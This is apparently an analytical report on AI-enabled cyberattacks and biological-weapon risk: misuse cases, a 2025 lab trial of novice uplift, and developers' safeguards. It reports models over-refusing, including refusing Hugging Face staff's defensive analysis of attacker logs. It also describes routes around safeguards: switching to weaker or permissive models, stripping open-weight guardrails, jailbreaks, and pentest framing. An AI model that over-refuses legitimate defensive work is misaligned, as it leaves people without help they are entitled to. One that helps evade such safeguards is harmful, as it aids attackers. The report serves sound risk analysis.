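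Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. In a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 per cent had used AI to make hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise AI agents rather than by their technical skill.

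Anthropic found no cases of attackers using its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, for hacking. Its restrictions may have prevented such misuse, or the company may have missed some. Attackers do want such models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased version of Claude by attacking roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, but failed.

### Free tools and the rise in Britain

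Attackers no longer have to build the software around the model themselves. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and AI agents divide up the work (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). The tool has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses.

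The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and other attackers had been using the AI tool ARTEX since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies were already circulating, and researchers counted more than 1,600 exposed control panels in November (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*).

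The known attacks vary widely in size. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists an attack on three South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, and a series of attacks in which a gang stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. It also gives figures for the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda and for an attack on customers of the backup provider ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the ConnectWise attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) makes clear that this figure counts attempted sign-ins. There were far fewer confirmed break-ins, as in other campaigns.

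| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | about 30 | "a handful" |
| The students' group (Anthropic) | about 50 | 3 described |
| Vapor Panda (iAfrica) | more than 200 | at least 9 |
| ConnectWise customers (iAfrica) | more than 2,250 | at least 162 |

The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which showed no visible resistance to requests presented as penetration testing. Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer can detect them or ban their accounts.

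Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which took services offline or gave intruders a foothold. The attackers mostly exploited simple failings such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The size of the rise is hard to judge. The NCSC's latest annual report counts 80 nationally significant incidents, but ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) notes that the report covers only the year to 31 August.

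On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, detected an attack and took down many of its online services as a precaution. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that his statement is not a completed forensic finding. The government has not named the attackers, the tools or the methods, so nobody outside the investigation can tell what the AI did and what people did.

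The online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit with 8.4 million recipients, was down for several days, but the department kept making about 2.5 million payments a day, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. In early December the Department for Work and Pensions said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that it had no evidence of lost customer data. This case is the weakest evidence about AI in the series, but it shows that an attack can disrupt a large public service even if the intruder takes nothing, because the department itself had to switch systems off.

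### New abilities or cheaper attacks

British and American officials seem to disagree about uplift, but both can be right because they are considering different attackers. The NCSC compares the tools with what attackers in general could already do. It says the tools gave attackers no capability that ordinary attackers lacked, and that the changes were in speed, persistence and cost. The FBI considers people with minimal technical expertise, and says that ARTEX lets them run complex operations against many targets at once.

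There is strong evidence that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, because investigators can time an intrusion and count its targets. There is less evidence that it gives unskilled people abilities they lacked. The ransomware seller with basic coding skills is a good example of someone who gained such abilities, and the lone activist may be another, but the students had relevant training and the spies probably had much more. Anthropic judges that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an informed guess because nobody has observed the same attackers working without AI. The possible zero-days are the best sign of a new ability, although skilled researchers found such flaws long before AI did.

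Speed and low cost can still change the outcome, even if the attacks become no cleverer. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker with time to try 20 organisations can expect one break-in, while one with time to try 2,000 can expect 100. Speed also leaves defenders less time to react. An intruder who gains control within three hours may finish before anyone has read the first alert.

### How far the damage falls short of catastrophe

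The attacks have reportedly involved stolen data, extortion and disrupted services, with no reported deaths. None comes near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but Karnofsky's lower figure of $10 billion is harder to rule out for the largest thefts. The Mexican breach would reach it if each stolen record eventually cost the people concerned and the state a combined $51 or so. But these losses would come gradually, mostly through fraud, which leaves time to respond. Stolen military technology could also do damage that can't be estimated from the number of records stolen.

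The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers belonging to an energy company's customers, which may be the closest any of these attackers came to physical systems. Anthropic reports this only as their claim. Most of the attackers whose motives are known wanted money or secrets and had little reason to cause mass destruction. Their record is therefore weak evidence about what someone seeking mass destruction could achieve with the same tools, or with the stronger models that Anthropic restricts.

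Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. The rise it reported in November 2026 does not confirm that prediction, because the NCSC says the attackers were exploiting weak passwords and poor configuration rather than unpatched flaws. The agency now considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its head, Richard Horne, expects both criminals and states to use AI more, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). An attack that shut down hospitals or the power supply could kill people, though none of the attacks in this series is known to have done so.

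## The 2026 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

Successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare and no AI-enabled one is known, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Researchers cannot study real cases, as they can with the dozens of cyberattacks in which people used AI, and have instead measured uplift in experiments with harmless substitutes. The largest of these was a randomized trial published in February 2026.

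### From knowing to making

Making and using a biological weapon takes planning, materials, laboratory work, production and release. Olvera expects AI to help most with planning, which is mostly reading and reasoning (*AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*). The later stages are physical, and researchers at the University of Cambridge call the move to them a "pinch point" because no design removes the need for repeated real tests.

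Many specialists think the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that access to materials and technology is not the real barrier, since much of the equipment has ordinary uses and is on sale. She reached this view through an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors at the bench, not from texts. If they are right, a model that can only describe a procedure can't give a novice the tacit knowledge needed to carry it out.

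### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

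The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the trial. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", because together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk. The virus does not cause disease and cannot multiply by itself, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that the products were not dangerous in combination.

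Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set objectives but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could not ask other people for help or study the subject at home. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provided part of the funding. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

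### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two would have put that group ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

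Because the internet group had five successes, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17 per cent, to pass the trial's test of statistical significance. Ten successes, twice the internet group's number, would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at completion rates this low, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

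The researchers had planned for much higher rates. They expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, or about 14 and 31 people. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large.

Most outsiders had also expected better results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. Their median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8 and 16 per cent.

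### What the separate tasks add

More people completed the individual tasks than the whole sequence, so the results for each task are more informative. The percentages below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
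| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. That result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, which made a significant result by chance more likely.

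AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the last step of cloning.

The researchers pooled the results of the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are given the data. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a measure fixed in advance, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison of four people with five.

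In the trial, AI probably helped novices modestly, if at all. The earlier example with invented numbers assumed that AI made an attacker ten times as likely to succeed. For novices using mid-2025 models, a gain that large in the laboratory now looks very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

### Written tests and developers' own trials

Written tests suggest a much larger effect. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments. Experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access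 to o3.

Models also help novices to answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, notes that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong.

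Developers have run their own trials, mostly on written plans and protocols:

- OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biologists at doctoral level and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.
- Anthropic had novices write attack plans in an early trial reported in 2025. AI helped them a little, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.
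- For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave doctoral-level experts a written task about reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran trials with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI earned 64 per cent of the available marks and the internet-only group 37 per cent, a significant difference, though the graders judged no plan fully viable.

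The gains in these trials have grown since 2024, but the trials used different tasks, participants and scoring, so the results do not establish a trend. Developers also chose the tasks and published the results themselves. Here too, a large effect could serve as advertising, but a small one makes a model easier to release, so the bias could run either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 based on such tests, before the laboratory trial's result was public.

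### Why a high score need not become a finished experiment

A written question already contains much of what a novice lacks, because an expert has noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the correct terms. A novice working alone at a bench may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect some of the models' ability.

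Novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. An expert would discard many of them, but a beginner may spend a week following one. In cloning, the AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to ask for the correct ones.

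Video may also teach the physical work better than text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants in the AI group could photograph their experiments and ask a model about them, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap. The AI users' belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight.

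Wrong advice may explain more of the failures than the first analysis suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Of the 60 who requested any materials, only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

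That is a success rate of 41 per cent for people who started with a workable plan. If all 60 had started with one and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32 per cent of the AI group against 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But it shows how a model could have a visible effect just by no longer making planning errors, without teaching anyone a physical skill. Hands-on skill would still matter a great deal, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

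### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics take the null result as confirmation that biology needs experts. Olvera stresses that making a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is below 1 per cent, so help with a few of them still leaves the overall chance very low. The trial covered only part of that sequence. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, produce anything in quantity or release it, and the virus they made is simpler to produce than influenza.

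Small improvements also compound, however, as they did on the cyber ranges. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of finishing would rise tenfold, from 0.8 to about 8 per cent, whereas making one step alone certain would only double it. The strength of Olvera's argument therefore depends on how many steps AI can improve, and she thinks it can improve only a few.

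The calculation also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, and the trial's results cast some doubt on this. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, about 2.2 per cent of the internet group and 2.8 per cent of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual shares were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Only nine people completed all three, so the difference may be partly luck, but it would make sense if the same few capable people tended to succeed at everything. If so, the trial's averages understate the danger posed by a capable novice.

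In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. They say a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks without supervision, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic techniques. Hundreds of thousands of people know these techniques, and about 7,500 students a year enter one competition in engineering biological systems.

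The trial gives mixed evidence on whether novices can learn laboratory techniques without a mentor. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive through several generations without a teacher or AI, although people had long thought of this as a craft passed on by mentors. But fewer than one in five in either group managed cloning or virus production. Students in a competition have teachers and teammates, so their success is weak evidence about someone working alone.

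The trial does not show that the models of 2025 could replace the mentor, except perhaps in cell culture. Others think AI can. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists as a near-term risk that models will substitute for know-how that once took decades to acquire. Richard Moulange, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, thinks tacit knowledge is ceasing to be a barrier.

The trial's conditions could have biased its results in either direction. A determined attacker might have many months instead of 156 hours, could study at night, and might recruit someone with training. But the participants had a furnished laboratory, a stock of the right materials and no need for secrecy. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world.

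The choice of novices matters more because, although they are the most numerous group, they start furthest from success. A trained biologist may be able to turn better advice into a result. The gains Anthropic measured among doctoral-level biologists are consistent with this, but they were in written work. No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Righetti expects that to be harder to study, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

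### The missing trial of 2026 models

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to exist. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described such trials as still to come. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and give better answers to badly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the models' answers rather than a completed experiment.

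Newer models look less capable in tests that imitate laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, showed AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to do so. The test is small, and the company that built it ran each agent only once per task. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI has since published a test of 100 routine tasks, arguing that charts chosen for scientific papers lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

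Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a similar gap among working scientists. It cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Robots might eventually make the dispute about hands-on skill less important. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 harmless protein-making reactions over six rounds, and machines carried them out. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. But this was one repetitive process in a specialised commercial facility, and it did not involve growing living cells, let alone a virus.

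The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect slow change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a new trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put that chance at 0.7 per cent. They had overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, and may since have overcorrected.

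A repeat of the same size could easily be inconclusive again. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group by the standard formula, more than four times as many as in 2025. A longer trial could use smaller groups, since more people would finish.

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four frontier models while it was running. Righetti therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for each model in between. He adds that this works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for open-weight models.

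## Safeguards on models that could help make biological weapons

Developers began guarding their models against biological misuse before they had good evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, "High" for biological risk. Both companies called these steps precautions.

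### Acting without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links its capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels". At level 2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and defends its parameters against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 adds protections against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy requires level 3 if a model has crossed the relevant threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

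Opus 4 fell into this area of doubt. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company did not know whether the model needed level 3, though it had been able to decide that the previous one did not. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 at level 2, as the Anthropic system card for the two models records. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests.)

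The forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity* makes a firmer claim, that a trial triggered the decision by showing that Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. But Anthropic never claimed that this gain showed a novice could make a weapon. Several other developers have since added restrictions because they also could not rule out that their models might help novices, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

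The case for acting on "we cannot rule it out" depends on a missed danger doing far more harm than a false alarm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm from a missed danger. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply that the average epidemic of this kind would kill some 1.4 million people.

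Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 20 chance that its model gives this much help, and its safeguards would prevent half the harm. The safeguards would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, enough to justify wrongly refusing many questions. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, they would be worth $50 million. "We cannot rule it out" is true in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how much a precaution is worth. It would also remain true indefinitely, because no test can prove that a model is harmless. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

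For Opus 4, the precaution may have come early. Novices in the laboratory trial used it and other models without classifiers, and AI helped them modestly if at all. However, the trial does not quite rule out a ten-point gain on its full sequence of tasks, which falls just inside the confidence interval, and the virus it used was simpler than influenza. Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Anthropic's other reason for the precaution has held up better, which was to build and test the protections before it needed them.

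### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing these, so a model reaches CB-2 only if it could functionally replace those experts.

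*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, lists Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1 because the model gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic has treated its later models the same way, including Mythos 5, Opus 5 and, according to its *Transparency Hub*, Sonnet 5.5.

The decision on CB-2 is harder. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, puts the model below that level but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true only because helping experts differs from replacing them. A team might work much faster with the model and still fail because it cannot recruit a specialist it needs.

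That distinction became more important in 2026, when Anthropic reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the help Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers might have met the earlier threshold and does not meet the new one.

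Anthropic sets the threshold, designs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has passed, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can check only part of this work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the judgement depends heavily on tests with human participants, and MCNAIR knows of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Tests with people are probably more realistic, but they are slow and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The Belfer Center has proposed that governments authorise private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models, using official technical standards.

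Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the point at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5, which is open to general users, with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology, even though it had not declared that any model had reached CB-2.

### From training to locked-down parameters

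The first layer of protection is training, where a developer can leave hazardous papers out of the data and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, says the best refusal training uses more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips to find weaknesses automatically and train against them.

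Classifiers check requests to a model and its answers in real time. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and they block only a narrow class of material. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Someone making a weapon would need a long series of reliable answers, so a single leaked fact that is already in textbooks matters much less.

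In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, prototype classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. The tests covered one early system and automated attacks, so skilled people might do better against it, and later versions might perform differently.

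Because nearly all users are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose ten conversations in every million were dangerous. A classifier that caught nearly all ten, but wrongly blocked about 0.38% of harmless conversations, would also block about 3,800 harmless ones. Only about one blocked conversation in 400 would be dangerous, so developers need other evidence before they act against a user.

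Anthropic monitors the use of its models as one safeguard. Software reviews conversations afterwards, and investigators look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its classifiers. A series of questions about a virus from one account may reveal more than a single question, which is one reason to keep records. Fable 5 users must accept that Anthropic retains their data for 30 days.

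The parameters need protection too, since a thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls in 2025, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters, which gives it time to notice a theft. At ten million bits a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to copy.

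### Who pays for a false alarm

An average rate of wrongful refusals doesn't show which users they affect. A virologist may get them every day, even if someone drafting letters never does. When the classifiers on Fable 5 flag a question, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls the range of biology questions that cause this "sometimes comically" broad.

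Refusals can also hinder people defending against harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how, after Hugging Face was hacked, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Public-health laboratories studying an outbreak could have the same problem, since they too must handle the dangerous material itself.

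Verified access is meant to reduce this burden. A developer checks a researcher's identity, institution and purpose, and then relaxes some restrictions. Anthropic itself offers Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a similar system for specialised biological AI tools, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Such schemes favour researchers at well-known institutions, who can prove their legitimacy most easily. They also assume that a legitimate institution has harmless aims, which is doubtful in some of the cases Anthropic has investigated.

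### Scientists whose aims nobody could establish

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five cases in which practising scientists, rather than novices, used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Some were in state-supported programmes, and they had accessed Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it or had concealed who they were. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published such evidence about its own platform.

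In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but this project was planned for a military institute. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts behind the request, but the operator of the platform that had provided access returned within days. The research continued. Claude gave editorial help on its results, while requests that Claude would have refused went to more permissive models.

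Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models, including Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released at the lower safety level a year earlier. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

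The classifiers blocked little of the work in the remaining cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they did not cover experts working on new compounds. It banned both researchers' accounts for evading its geographical restrictions, which is much easier to judge than a scientist's intentions.

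Scientists in a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users.

The report is therefore weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is more alarming, though the article mentions that the scientists' aims are uncertain. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are better evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic concludes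 that no classifier can permit the beneficial work in such fields while preventing the harmful work, and that only verified access can make the most advanced biological abilities safe to offer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it already sells verified access, but the toxin cases support it.

### Poorly guarded and open-weight models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Protection varies greatly between companies and between kinds of danger, and some defences fail quickly and cheaply. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, they reported only a minimum cost, since a failed search does not prove that none exists. A careful developer can protect only its own models, and an attacker it turns away can try another company's. A safeguard therefore prevents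 less harm than its test results suggest.

Casper and his colleagues at the Belfer Center build on this in a 2026 "pre-mortem", a study that imagines a disaster and works back to its likely causes. They define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far below the severity at which OpenAI tracks a danger. They expect such an incident to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly guarded model that a company runs itself. Casper thinks a company that uses every available layer of safeguards can make its model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure.

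Open-weight models lack most of those layers because developers do not control the machines that run them. Refusal training remains in the published parameters, but Casper says removing it costs at most a few thousand dollars. He counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit. Unmodified open-weight models refused about as reliably as closed ones, but every model with its guardrails removed failed. One small Meta model from 2024 fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after its guardrails were removed. The test covered terrorism in general and measured whether a model answered, so it does not show that the answers would help anyone carry out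 an attack, least of all a biological one.

Casper says open models stay about six months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Casper applies this figure to hacking but is more cautious about biology, where there is less open research. If it did hold in biology, an open model comparable with Opus 4 would have existed by about the end of 2025, and one comparable with Mythos 5 would follow around the end of 2026. Safeguards on each closed model would then give society about half a year of extra time. The delay could be longer if developers of open models remove hazardous material from the training data, or shorter if someone trains an open model in virology.

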